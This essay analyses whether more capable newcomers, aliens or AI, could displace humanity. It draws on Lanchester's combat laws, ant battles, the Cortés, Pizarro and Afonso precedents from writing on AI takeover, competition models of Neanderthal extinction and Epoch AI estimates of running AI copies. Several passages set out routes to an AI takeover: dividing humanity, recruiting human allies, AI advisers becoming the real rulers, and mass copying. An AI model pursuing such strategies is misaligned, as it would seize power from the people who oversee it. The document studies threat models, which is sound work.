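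However, newcomers could learn what humans already know. Dynomight's aliens could use a library, and language models learn from much of what humans have written. Grace herself guesses that AI systems would be better than humans at absorbing shared knowledge and coordinating, so they might be in a stronger position than a comparison of individual minds suggests. AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025) argues that because AIs are easy to copy, they can pass on a new skill almost at once, while a human surgeon has to spend years training a successor. Aliens who breed and learn like humans would lack this advantage, so this reply is stronger for AI.

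The ability to build up a culture depends partly on mental ability. Chimpanzees live on the same planet as human libraries and factories but can't use them. Shared knowledge may explain most of the difference between Alice and Bob, but not why only humans have accumulated so much of it.

Some achievements also depend on the best single mind. Grace imagines a mathematical problem of difficulty 10 when the best humans can manage only 9. Adding more people who can manage 9 may not help, so the first AI to solve it has surpassed all of human society while being only slightly better than the best mathematician. Building weapons or running a country is different because it combines the work of many people.

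Grace sees other limits on what intelligence can do. Nobody can make a fork that is twice as good as today's, and even a superb forecaster could probably not predict the weather much further ahead than people do. These limits matter less in a contest, where a side only has to be better than its opponent. What humans allow the newcomers to do matters more. An AI without property, a vote or anyone's trust would find it hard to turn intelligence into power, and its owners would collect its wages. So the objection is a reason to expect humans to lose control more slowly, provided that they keep withholding property, votes and trust.

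### Whether general intelligence endangers the species that has it

David Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, doubts that general intelligence is much of an advantage. He measures success by how long a line of organisms lasts. Modern humans have existed for about 300,000 years, horseshoe crabs for more than 450 million, and cyanobacteria for around three billion. Klotz cites research which found that mammals with larger brains face a greater risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters and wean their young later. When an asteroid ended the age of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago, small bodies, broad diets and burrowing helped animals survive. Researchers have not linked intelligence to survival.

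Klotz then describes what he calls the existential risk paradox: general intelligence may be the only biological strategy that threatens its own species' existence, through dangers such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Humans needed about 290,000 years to develop agriculture and only another 10,000 to develop nuclear weapons. He thinks the danger lies in the ability to change the world faster than one can foresee the results, so even an AI with good goals would pose the same danger.

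His figures compare one species with whole groups of species. "Horseshoe crabs" covers several genera, so a fair comparison would be with a group like the primates, which have lasted much longer than 300,000 years. The list also includes only survivors, leaving out groups like the trilobites, which were no more intelligent than horseshoe crabs and died out. As Klotz concedes, no animal in any past mass extinction could have deflected an asteroid, so those events don't show whether human-like intelligence helps a species survive. The paradox is more convincing, but it also rests on one species, which has not yet destroyed itself.

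Even if Klotz is right, residents have little reason to feel reassured. He accepts that among humans, the more technologically sophisticated group tends to prevail over decades and centuries, which is the period that matters here. Newcomers who would ruin themselves in ten thousand years could easily displace humanity first. They could also ruin themselves sooner, while sharing a planet with us.

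### Lanchester's two laws of combat

In 1916, the English engineer Frederick Lanchester gave a way to calculate how much better at fighting the newcomers would have to be to make up for their small numbers in a battle. Johnson and MacKay (2015) explain his reasoning in *Fight the power*. Suppose that N newcomers, each with fighting ability a, face R residents, each with fighting ability r.

In the first kind of battle everyone fights in duels. If p pairs are fighting at any moment, each side loses members at a rate that depends on the number of duels and the ability of its opponents:

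dN/dt = −r × p  and  dR/dt = −a × p.

Dividing one equation by the other removes both p and time, leaving dN/dR = r/a. The ratio of losses stays the same throughout the battle. Adding up the losses from the starting numbers N₀ and R₀ gives

a(N₀ − N) = r(R₀ − R),

so the newcomers win if aN₀ > rR₀. This is the linear law, under which strength equals quality times number.

In the second kind of battle everyone can attack at once, and several fighters can pick on the same opponent. Each side now loses members in proportion to the whole of the opposing force:

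dN/dt = −rR  and  dR/dt = −aN.

Dividing again gives aN dN = rR dR, and adding up the losses gives

a(N₀² − N²) = r(R₀² − R²).

Under the square law, a force's strength equals its quality times the square of its number, so the newcomers win if aN₀² > rR₀². Number is squared because a larger force both deals more blows and spreads the enemy's blows over more targets. An army that is 20 percent larger therefore beats one whose soldiers are 30 percent better, since 1.2² is 1.44, which is more than 1.3. Under the linear law, which does not square number, the army with better soldiers would win.

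Heilman expected trouble at a population of 100,000 newcomers. The world's 8 billion humans would outnumber them by 80,000 to one. Each newcomer would have to be more than 80,000 times as effective as a human under the linear law, and more than 80,000² = 6.4 billion times as effective under the square law. Some military analysts use an exponent of 1.5 as a compromise for modern war, which gives about 23 million. Even under the linear law, each of the original thirty aliens would have to match about 267 million people.

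The linear law fits hand-to-hand fighting along a narrow front, where extra soldiers can only wait behind their comrades. It also fits unaimed fire into an area, because a larger force fires more shots but also presents more targets. The square law fits aimed fire on open ground and raids in which a group catches a few victims alone. Johnson and MacKay contrast two battles in Wyoming. In 1866 about two thousand Sioux surrounded 81 cavalrymen and killed them all. The next year a thousand Sioux charged up a ravine toward a small party behind wagons, and only those at the front could fight. The party held out, but it also had cover and new breech-loading rifles, so the shape of the ground was not the only difference.

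A skillful commander can partly choose which law applies. At Thermopylae, a few hundred Spartans used a mountain pass to hold off tens of thousands of Persians for three days. At Trafalgar, Nelson cut through a larger fleet and concentrated his attack on part of it. Dividing the enemy helps a great deal under the square law. If 100 soldiers fight 100 equally capable enemies in one battle, both sides are wiped out, but if they fight the same enemies in two groups of 50, one after the other, they win with 71 survivors.

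By the same arithmetic, if the newcomers could fight humanity in k equal groups, one at a time, the advantage they need under the square law would fall from 6.4 billion to 6.4 billion divided by k. With 200 groups, roughly one for each country, they would need an advantage of 32 million. With 80,000 groups they would need 80,000, the same as under the linear law. Intelligence may therefore help the newcomers more by keeping humanity divided than by making each of them a better fighter.

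The evidence from human battles favors the linear law. Early studies supported the square law, but Johnson and MacKay report that later work on land, air and combined battles more often found results close to the linear law. They think the weaker side can usually prevent its opponents from using all their numbers. This would help the newcomers, although the 80,000-fold advantage they would need is still enormous.

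### Tests on ants and other animals

Ants seem ideal for testing Lanchester's laws because they fight in large groups, but Cerny and colleagues (2018) pointed out that studies since 1993 had tested only consequences of the laws and not the laws themselves. Clifton and colleagues (2022), who used termites in *An Experimental Test of Lanchester's Models of Combat*, still described the models as not thoroughly tested.

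Some of the indirect evidence fits the square law. *Ant wars*, a study of leaf-cutting ants, found that colonies switched from sending medium and large workers to sending mainly small ones once a war with another nest began. The square law favors this switch because a colony can raise many small ants with the resources needed for a few large ones. Against large animals, the colonies seem to rely on big soldiers.

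For *Modeling Warfare in Social Animals* (2014), Santarlasci, Martelloni and colleagues staged battles in small dishes between two related ant species. *Lasius paralienus* is slightly larger and wins more duels. *Lasius neglectus* is more aggressive, and two or three of its workers will attack one opponent together. The table gives the average number of survivors from five battles at each set of starting numbers, and the ratio of deaths calculated from those averages.

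| Duelists at start | Cooperators at start | Duelists alive after five hours | Cooperators alive after five hours | Cooperators dead per dead duelist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 7.6 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 10 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 11 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 12 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 13 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 14 | 2.2 | 10.6 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 15 | 1.4 | 12.6 | 0.7 |

The even battle gives an estimate of the duelists' quality. Under the linear law, one duelist is worth about 2.7 cooperators, so five duelists should be able to beat as many as 13. Under the square law, a duelist is worth about 2.1, and five should lose to any group larger than seven. The duelists did well against ten, and the results turned sharply against them only between 13 and 14. The linear law predicts this turning point well but can't account for the collapse in the ratio of deaths beyond it. That collapse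 looks like the effect of cooperators ganging up. With only five battles in each row, some of the pattern may be chance.

Santarlasci and colleagues doubt that Lanchester's equations suit animals, which mostly fight at close quarters and rarely have anything like a long-range weapon. Lymbery and colleagues (2023), in *Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare*, found that small armies of strong fighters did better on complicated ground than on open ground, both in simulated video game battles and in fights between large Australian meat ants and more numerous, smaller Argentine ants. *Testing the predictions of Lanchester's laws of combat*, a study of fire ants, found, however, that in colonies with many small workers, moving the fight from an open arena to tunnels made no significant difference to deaths.

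The ants in these experiments differ in quality by a factor of two or three. Nobody has tested either law with one side thousands of times as effective as the other, and no animal experiment comes near the ratios that newcomers would face.

### Why open combat may be the wrong model

Lanchester's equations describe two united sides that fight until one is gone. The world's eight billion people have never been united, and most of them would never take part in a battle. Sensible newcomers would avoid such a contest, and could instead trade, give advice, take jobs and support one human faction against another. A population can also be displaced with little fighting, as may have happened to the Neanderthals.

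The starting numbers may not last either, particularly for AI. Grace argues that the outcome depends on how much thinking the AIs do in total and how much of it serves their own goals. AIs with a combined capability only slightly above von Neumann's probably could not take over the world, but AIs equal to a million human civilizations probably could. Between these extremes, the number of copies matters as much as how capable each one is.

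In a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a group can take over without being stronger than everyone else combined. He thought people who assumed otherwise were using an overly simple model of conquest, and he had already collected three historical cases in which much weaker groups succeeded.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Kokotajlo's essay behind that talk, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, begins with Hernán Cortés, who landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, had more than 200,000 inhabitants. Cortés talked his way in, took the emperor hostage and ruled through him. When a Spanish force twice the size of his own came to arrest him, he marched to the coast, defeated it and added the survivors to his army. When the city rose against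 the Spaniards, he escaped with heavy losses and found shelter with the Tlaxcalans, who were already thinking of rebelling against the Aztecs. He came back in 1521 and took the city.

Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The emperor had just won a civil war against his brother and agreed to meet Pizarro, who ambushed his party, took him prisoner and issued orders through him. Pizarro then murdered him and worked with some of the Inca generals. The Spanish took another four decades to gain complete control. Afonso de Albuquerque set out to seize the main ports of the Indian Ocean for Portugal and had largely succeeded by 1513, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers. Some of his enemies had more cannons than he did.

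Kokotajlo thought that better technology explained only part of this. He asked readers to imagine that Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and left. He doubted that they would have conquered Mexico, even though they knew the country better. He guessed that they would have lacked the strategic and diplomatic cunning that the invaders had gained from earlier conquests. He concluded that an AI only somewhat better than its opponents in technology and cunning might occasionally take over a large part of the world.

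Local allies weaken this conclusion the most. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors at the final assault, facing 80,000 to 300,000 Aztecs. On their own, the Spaniards would have needed to be at least 80 times as effective as their enemies under the linear law, and at least 6,400 times under the square law. With their allies, their army was roughly as large as the Aztecs', so a modest advantage could decide the battle. It makes as much sense to say that other native peoples defeated the Aztecs with Spanish help, and that the Spanish then took control.

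In *The Aztec Empire*, Matt Gardiner treats the empire as a case study in hegemony and defection. He also warns that Spanish writers presented the conquest as a just war and belittled the people they conquered to excuse their own conduct. Much of the evidence for Spanish cunning and Aztec misjudgment comes from these writers, so it deserves some suspicion.

Epidemics are the other main objection. A reader of Kokotajlo's essay cited Charles Mann, Alfred Crosby and Jared Diamond as historians who attribute European conquests in the Americas mostly to Old World diseases. Smallpox wrecked the Aztec chain of command before the final assault. It also reached the Incas before Pizarro did, killing the old emperor and his successor, and a civil war followed. Europeans did not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, which the reader attributed to African immunity. But Europeans in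 Africa were also dying of malaria, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of having no epidemic to help them.

The order of events in Mexico suggests that cunning and surprise were enough to get Cortés into the palace but not to keep him there. He captured the emperor before smallpox had spread through the country, but the city's inhabitants soon drove him out. His lasting victory came after the epidemic had struck and tens of thousands of allies had joined him.

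Kokotajlo accepted the point about disease and added that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos and disruption. He withdrew that qualification after reading three long histories. Afonso is his best evidence, because neither plague nor civil war helped the Portuguese. But Afonso took ports rather than whole empires, had reinforcements from home, and also depended on local allies. Kokotajlo had gone looking for a third success to match the other two, so his examples don't show how often small expeditions fail.

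The conquistadors had more experience of conquest than the people they conquered, but they were not more intelligent. Kokotajlo therefore has to assume that greater intelligence would give an AI the same advantage. That is plausible if the AI has read the history of every conquest, but the three cases cannot confirm it.

The cases show that newcomers need not be stronger than all the residents together. They need to be useful enough for some residents to want them as allies, and to hold on to power once the fighting is over. The Tlaxcalans had their own reasons for wanting the Aztecs gone, and after the victory the Spanish broke their treaties with their native allies and ruled the whole region. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI takeover might look like a conflict between people with AI advisers and people without them, in which the advisers end up as the real rulers of the winning side. If slightly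 more than half of humanity fought for the newcomers, the newcomers would need no advantage in combat.

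## How population growth could end coexistence

Two species can share a region for centuries without fighting, and one can still die out because the other uses the food, land or fuel it needs. Each generation of the declining species leaves slightly too few surviving children to replace itself. Newcomers who want to avoid a fight could take over a planet this way without anyone intending it.

### Competition without fighting

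Ecologists describe this kind of displacement with two equations that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed in the 1920s. If N₁ is the number of residents in an area and N₂ the number of newcomers, then

dN₁/dt = rN₁ × (1 − (N₁ + bN₂)/M₁)

dN₂/dt = rN₂ × (1 − (N₂ + bN₁)/M₂).

Here r is the rate at which a population grows when it has plenty of room. M is the carrying capacity, the largest population the area can support with a given level of skill and technology. The competition coefficient b measures how much the two species' needs overlap. If b is 0, they don't affect each other, and if b is 1, an extra newcomer takes up as much of the residents' room as an extra resident would. The expression in brackets is the share of the capacity that remains unused, and a population shrinks when this share falls below zero.

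Suppose the newcomers have filled the area, so that N₂ = M₂, and only a few residents are left. The residents then grow at the rate r(1 − bM₂/M₁), so they can recover only if

M₁ > bM₂.

Under this condition, intelligence matters only if it lets the newcomers sustain a larger population or changes how much they need the same resources as the residents. Fighting ability and the number of newcomers who first landed are not part of the condition.

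### Skills that make room for more people

If carrying capacities never change, the species that can live more densely is certain to win. Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki (2016) made capacity depend on culture in *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans*. In their model, larger populations invent more, and better tools support larger populations. A species on its own can therefore settle at either a small population with simple tools or a large one with advanced tools, depending on its history.

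When two such species meet, a small population with advanced tools can crowd out a larger one, even if both learn equally well. Gilpin and colleagues found this outcome more likely when populations grow faster than culture changes, because a small group can then grow large enough to sustain its skills before it loses them.

*Ecocultural range-expansion scenarios for the replacement or assimilation of Neanderthals* (Wakano, Gilpin and colleagues, 2018) modeled the populations spreading across a landscape and tracked the density of people with a useful skill, such as making small stone blades. *The effect of spatial bottleneck on human eco-cultural range expansion* (Kumata, Kadowaki and Wakano, 2026) added geographical barriers. In its main example, b is 0.5, and a square kilometer supports 20 people, or 50 once 13 people there have the skill. People learn and forget the skill at equal rates,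 so half of any population has it, and reaching 13 skilled people takes a population of 26. The numbers are illustrative, and only their ratios affect the outcome.

All of these values are the same for both species. The newcomers' only advantage is that they start at a density of 50 in their homeland, while the residents live at 20. This choice reflects a dispute among archaeologists, some of whom see no substantial difference in intelligence between Neanderthals and the modern humans who replaced them.

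The two species could settle at the densities where both growth rates are zero. The last row uses a much smaller overlap, which Wakano and colleagues also studied.

| Overlap b | Who lives densely enough to keep the skill | Residents per km² | Newcomers per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Neither species | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| 0.5 | Newcomers only | 0 | 50 |
| 0.5 | Both species | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 0.1 | Newcomers only | 15.2 | 48.5 |

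The residents die out only in the second row. If the residents also lived densely enough to keep the skill, both species could survive in larger numbers than before. With little overlap, the residents would lose about a quarter of their original population of 20 and then hold steady. The boundary between survival and extinction is b = 20/50 = 0.4. The models leave out the residents' most obvious defense, which is to learn the skill from the newcomers.

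### Two waves and a narrow corridor

The newcomers spread across a map in two waves. In the first, a few of them enter land where the resident population is 20. They grow at r(1 − 0.5 × 20/20), half their maximum rate, because they can use some resources that the residents do not. Both populations then settle at 13.3. Only about 6.7 of those newcomers have the skill, too few to raise their capacity, so both populations would stay at 13.3 if the area were isolated.

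However, more newcomers keep arriving from the crowded land behind them. Where this inflow lifts their number past 26, their capacity jumps to 50 and they keep multiplying even without further arrivals. Once they pass 40, the residents can no longer replace themselves at any density, because half of 40 equals the residents' entire capacity of 20. Kumata and colleagues assume that a population with plenty of room doubles every 15 years, which implies that once the newcomers had reached 50, the last residents would halve in number about every 60 years.

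The first wave moves at

v₁ = 2√(r(1 − b)D),

where D measures how far people roam. With the example's values this is about 0.96 kilometers a year, while the second wave covers only 0.2. A place 1,000 kilometers from the starting line would therefore see its first newcomers after about 1,000 years, and the second wave would arrive about 3,900 years after them. In the meantime, more than 250 generations of residents would live beside newcomers whose numbers were no longer rising.

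The second wave can also fail. An approximate condition that Wakano and colleagues derived implies that the wave would run backward if the skill needed a density above about 30, instead of 26. The newcomers' crowded homeland would thin out, and both species would end up at a density of 13.3 everywhere.

A narrow corridor between two large habitats has a similar effect. The first wave always gets through, because even a few migrants can multiply on the far side. The second wave depends on a dense population, which spreads sideways and thins out as it leaves the corridor. If the density falls too far, the newcomers lose the skill that supported them. In simulations by Kumata and colleagues, a corridor about 29 kilometers wide stopped the second wave, while one about 44 kilometers wide delayed it for roughly a thousand years.

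They explain the blocking by the curve of the wave's front. In units where r and D both equal 1, a front leaving a corridor of width W has a curvature of about 1/W and moves at roughly

V = v₂ − 1/W,

where v₂ is its speed on open ground, so it stops if 1/W is greater than v₂. This works well for slow waves, which even wide corridors can stop. In the main example it is only a rough guide, since it gives a critical width of 3.3 when the simulations gave about 2.2.

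Kumata and colleagues suggest that something similar happened at the Sinai Peninsula. People in the Levant developed a small-blade technology that spread to Sinai but not into northeastern Africa, although modern humans lived on both sides. The model treats barriers as impassable, so it probably exaggerates their effect. A technology can also stop at a border because the people on the other side have no use for it.

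In these equations, greater intelligence could mean learning faster or forgetting less, either of which raises the skilled share of the population. Newcomers living at 13.3 beside the residents would reach 13 skilled people only if about 98 percent of them had the skill. On their own land, where they could live at 20, 65 percent would be enough. So a small group of clever newcomers without a crowded homeland would do better to settle together than to scatter among the residents, and residents who wanted to slow them down would prefer that they scatter.

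### Whether Neanderthals disappeared this way

Neanderthals had lived in Europe for hundreds of thousands of years when modern humans arrived about 45,000 years ago. According to Stanford News (2016), the Neanderthals were gone within about 5,000 years. Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008) concluded in *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion*, from climate simulations and archaeological sites, that the two species used similar habitats, which suggests a high value of b. According to *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP*, nobody has substantiated the idea that the two species fought directly. This evidence is consistent with modern humans displacing Neanderthals through competition.

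It also fits a simpler explanation, that there were too few Neanderthals. Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, simulated Neanderthal populations of 50 to 5,000 with no modern humans present. They gave the Neanderthals the birth and death rates of recent hunter-gatherers, ran each simulation for 10,000 years, and looked at three problems of small populations: inbreeding, random runs of bad luck in births and deaths, and the Allee effect, which is the difficulty of finding mates and helpers when few people are around. They described the Allee effect with the formula

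share of women giving birth each year = p₀ × N/(N + A),

where p₀ is the share in a large population, N the population size, and A the strength of the effect.

In the simulations, inbreeding alone threatened only populations of about 50. The Allee effect, in which individuals in small populations reproduce less, was more dangerous. With a population of 1,000 and an Allee parameter (A) of 301, the average gap between births rose from three years to about four, and all ten simulated populations died out. Gaps of four years are common among living hunter-gatherers, so a small change in birth spacing could have been enough to cause extinction.

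But the result depends heavily on how large and how connected the Neanderthal population was. Estimates of their total number run from 5,000 to 70,000. In a single connected population of 70,000, the same value of A would lengthen the gap between births by about five days, and A would have to be about 19,600 to cause extinction. The explanation therefore works best if Neanderthals lived in small groups that seldom met, and genetic studies suggest that they were isolated. Vaesen and colleagues think modern humans may have increased this isolation by settling between the groups. That would also help explain why Neanderthals died out when they did, since they had survived in small numbers for hundreds of thousands of years before they had neighbors.

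Kolodny and Feldman (2017) showed in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration* that migration alone could have been enough for modern humans to replace the Neanderthals. In their model, neither species has any advantage, but modern humans keep arriving from Africa, and chance eventually eliminates the Neanderthals.

In *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025) propose that Neanderthals were absorbed through interbreeding with modern humans rather than dying out. In their model, small parties of modern humans repeatedly join Neanderthal groups and have children with them, and after 10,000 to 30,000 years almost no Neanderthal ancestry is left in those groups. People outside Africa still carry some Neanderthal DNA, so the two species did interbreed. Absorption seems too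 slow to explain a disappearance within 5,000 years, although Amadei and colleagues point to evidence of much earlier interbreeding, which would have given the process more time.

Climate scientists at South Korea's Institute for Basic Science reached the opposite conclusion. Their simulations, described in Popular Archaeology's *Supercomputer model simulations reveal cause of Neanderthal extinction*, reproduced the Neanderthals' rapid disappearance only when modern humans were better competitors. Interbreeding and abrupt climate change could not produce it. The speed of the disappearance favors competition but doesn't rule out a combination of causes. A population already weakened by its small size would have lost a competition sooner.

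The explanations based on migration or absorption depend on a much larger population outside Europe from which people kept arriving, as does the second wave in the competition models. Dynomight's thirty aliens have no such source of newcomers, because no more ships are coming. AI has something like one, since its owners can always make more copies.

### Why eight billion people are a different case

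The dangers that Vaesen and colleagues modeled do not apply to humanity today. Eight billion people have no trouble finding mates, and a run of bad luck in births could not wipe them out. The newcomers would be at risk instead, because thirty aliens are fewer than the smallest group in the simulations, the only one that inbreeding alone could endanger. Absorption is equally unlikely, because neither aliens from another biosphere nor software could have children with humans.

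Humans could also copy the newcomers' tools, which the residents in these models cannot do. This would move humans from the second row of the table above to the third. How much it would help depends on the capability gap. People could probably learn to use a better battery without fully understanding its chemistry, but they might be unable to run an economy in which every important decision required more intelligence than they had.

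Unlike the foragers in the models, who lose food to whoever reaches it first, modern residents own the land and power stations and can refuse to sell. Newcomers with something valuable to offer could still buy this property gradually, and each sale might make sense to the seller.

The condition M₁ > bM₂ does carry over, so newcomers who need little of what humans need have a low b and can coexist with them at first. But if skill keeps raising M₂, bM₂ will eventually exceed M₁ unless b is exactly zero. If b is 0.001, the environment would have to be able to support over a thousand times as many newcomers as humans. Biological aliens on Earth would probably never reach such numbers, but software might. It needs no food but would still compete with people for land and electricity.

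### Testing "100,000" and "200 years"

Heilman forecast about two hundred good years, with the danger rising as the aliens approached a population of 100,000. A population that starts at N₀ and grows by a fraction g each year reaches N after

t = ln(N/N₀) / ln(1 + g)

years. From 1,000 to 100,000 takes about 200 years at 2.3 percent a year, which is slightly faster than the world's human population grew at its peak in the 1960s. If the numbers doubled every year, it would take less than seven.

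The starting population of 1,000 is an assumption, and Dynomight's scenario has thirty aliens, so the table gives the time to reach 100,000 from different starting points. Vaesen and colleagues calculated the lowest growth rate in the table for hunter-gatherers without small-population problems. The 15-year doubling time comes from Kumata and colleagues.

| Newcomers at the start | 0.8% a year | 2.3% a year | Doubling every 15 years | Doubling every year |
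|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1,018 years | 357 years | 176 years | 12 years |
| 1,000 | 578 years | 203 years | 100 years | 7 years |
| 10,000 | 289 years | 101 years | 50 years | 3 years |

Thirty aliens would have to grow by 4.1 percent a year to reach 100,000 in two hundred years. Small groups with plenty of land and food can grow about that fast, but at humanity's peak growth rate of 2 percent a year, the aliens would need about 410 years. So if they breed at the human rate, Heilman's estimate of two hundred years is cautious, and humans would have longer to catch up than he allowed.

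The figure of 100,000 is harder to defend. In the competition equations, 100,000 newcomers with b at 0.5 take up as much room as 50,000 people, too few for humanity as a whole to notice. The newcomers would have to consume vastly more per head than humans do before anyone felt crowded. The closest equivalent to Heilman's number in these models is the skill threshold, the population a group needs to maintain its own technology. Newcomers depend on what the residents make until their population passes that threshold. Nobody knows what it would be for a more intelligent species with modern technology, and it could be well above or below 100,000.

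An error in the threshold matters far less if the population grows fast. Suppose the dangerous number is really a million. The newcomers would need another century to reach it at 2.3 percent growth a year, but only a little over three more years if they doubled every year. Starting from 1,000 and doubling yearly, they would outnumber today's humans in 23 years.

### How many copies of an AI can run at once

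A human worker takes about two decades to raise and train, whereas a company can load a finished AI model onto as many chips as it has. The research group Epoch AI observed in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (October 2025) that companies have been doubling the number of AI chips every year, which nobody can do with the human population.

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI then had enough hardware to run about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90 percent range from 400,000 to about 300 million. The calculation starts from the roughly 19 trillion tokens, or word fragments, that GPT-5 was producing each day. If a person thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours, they produce about 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers.

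But a model may need more tokens than a person to do the same job. On software tasks from the evaluator METR, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens for work that takes a person an hour, which lowers the number to between 2.4 and 24 million. Epoch's estimate combines the two methods. A third method, which divides OpenAI's computing power by a rough figure for the human brain's, gives only about 100,000.

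All of these figures cover only tasks that AI could already do in 2025, so they do not mean that OpenAI could have replaced 7 million employees. They do show that Heilman's threshold is the wrong test for AI. More than a year ago, one company already had about 100,000 copies by even the lowest estimate, and no takeover followed, because those copies could not do most of what people do. Once a model is capable enough to be dangerous, its copies will not stay rare for long.

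Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025, Nvidia's newest generation of chips could together produce between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens a second from a large open model, depending on how much text each request included. Users expect at least 35 tokens a second, so those chips could serve at most about 14 million to 570 million conversations at once. The low end applies to long documents and projects, the kind of work an independent agent would do. These chips made up roughly 40 percent of the world's AI computing power, and Epoch AI expected the capacity to run a model of fixed size to grow 3.4-fold a year.

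OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips to run its models, or roughly one chip for every 15 digital workers. Epoch AI data published in January 2026 put the global stock of AI chips above 15 million H100 equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. If all of them had run models as OpenAI's did, they would have supported about 220 million workers, roughly the population of Brazil. Growth of 3.4-fold a year would turn 220 million into 8 billion in about three years. The uncertainty in Epoch's first estimate applies fully here, so the true starting number could be more than ten times higher or lower than 220 million.

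A count of copies can also mislead because software can run at different speeds. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicted that a leading company would be able to run about a million superintelligent copies by the end of 2027, each thinking 50 times as fast as a human. Together they would do as much thinking as 50 million people who never slept. The forecast assumes large gains in efficiency that may not arrive on time.

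### What limits copying

The supply of chips limits copying first. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Even the slower rate is far faster than any human population can grow.

Those chips need electricity. By July 2026 AI computing was drawing tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Power stations and grid connections take years to build, and people near them often object.

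Money is the other constraint. According to figures in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a one-gigawatt data center costs about $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. Investors will pay for data centers only while they expect the copies to earn the money back. That expectation is reasonable for some tasks. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 could do a debugging job for $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for a software engineer's time.

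Better software can raise the number of copies without any new chips. If a company's budget grows by a factor of s in a year and the cost of running a model of a given ability falls by a factor of c, the number of copies it can afford grows by a factor of s × c. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collects several estimates of how fast prices fall when performance stays the same. One is 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Another is 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on a harder one.

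OpenAI's spending on computing has been growing about threefold a year, according to Epoch AI. Combined with the slowest of those price falls, this would let the company run almost ten times as many copies of an AI of fixed ability each year. A population of 1,000 would then pass 100,000 in about two years. The number of copies may grow more slowly than this, because a company can cut its prices without cutting its costs.

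Companies also use much of the saving to make each copy smarter. Models often do better when they can think for longer before answering, but GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* points out that this takes more computing per copy, which leaves room for fewer copies. The most capable model at any moment may therefore be scarce and expensive, though probably not for long, because the same ability becomes much cheaper within a year or two.

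Demand for tokens seems to be growing about tenfold a year, roughly three times as fast as the supply, so AI agents already compete with one another for chips. They are close to their carrying capacity. Unlike rabbits or Neanderthals, AIs can work directly on raising that capacity, by designing better chips or finding ways to run the same model on fewer of them.

The same feedback between skill and numbers drives the second wave in the Neanderthal models. The leading AI laboratories had only about 10,000 employees when Epoch AI made its estimate. Once AI could do their research, a few percent of 7 million digital workers would outnumber them many times over. For now, people own the chips and decide whether to build more, which gives them some control over how many copies run, as long as they are willing to leave useful work undone.

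## When the harm came in contacts between human societies

The history of European expansion is useful for assessing Heilman's forecast of two hundred good years because it shows how long after contact the harm began. But the societies that met differed in technology, immunity and numbers, not in intelligence, so we can't learn from their history what a more capable mind would do to a less capable one.

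### Crash and recovery in Brazil

The best figures come from Brazil, where outsiders were still making first contact with forest peoples late in the twentieth century. *Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America* (Hamilton, Walker and Kesler, 2014) compiles census records for the 238 Indigenous societies in Brazil that have had contact and survived. It dates contact from the start of sustained peaceful dealings with settlers, missionaries or officials, so a group could have spent decades fighting or avoiding outsiders before that date.

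About 75 percent of the known societies had died out since colonization. Among the surviving societies whose records capture a decline around the time of contact, three in four lost more than 80 percent of their people. Populations reached their lowest point an average of 8.6 years after contact. Most were growing again within a decade, at around 4 percent a year, one of the fastest rates recorded in any human population. A curve that Hamilton and colleagues fitted to the first twenty years levels off at a lower growth rate of 2.8 percent. Part of the growth came from immigration and from groups merging. Epidemics had also killed mainly the very young and the old, so an unusually large share of the people left could have children.

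Even at these rates, recovery takes a long time. A population that has lost 80 percent of its people must grow fivefold to get back to where it was, which takes

ln 5 / ln 1.04 ≈ 41 years

at 4 percent a year, and about 58 years at 2.8 percent.

Much of the loss came before peaceful contact. For 22 groups, population estimates made on average 45 years before contact were 5.5 times as large as the population at contact. In a partly different set of 24 groups, the population fell by an average of 43 percent after contact. A group that suffered both average losses would be left with 0.57/5.5, or about 10 percent, of its earlier population. Staying away from outsiders had not kept these people safe, since diseases can spread through neighboring groups, and raiders and loggers can come uninvited.

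Hamilton and colleagues also simulated the century after contact, raising death rates in the first twenty years to match the recorded population crashes. The chance of extinction ranged from 98 percent for a population of 2 to about zero for populations above 500. The median group had 245 people at contact. The simulations left out inbreeding and any later loss of land, so the real risks were probably higher. Humanity is far too numerous to face this danger, since even a 90 percent loss would leave 800 million people.

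Populations declined at very different speeds. According to *The Articulation of the Indigenous Peoples of Brazil*, the Nambikwara lost 90 percent of their population in 8 years, while the Munduruku lost 93 percent over 81 years.

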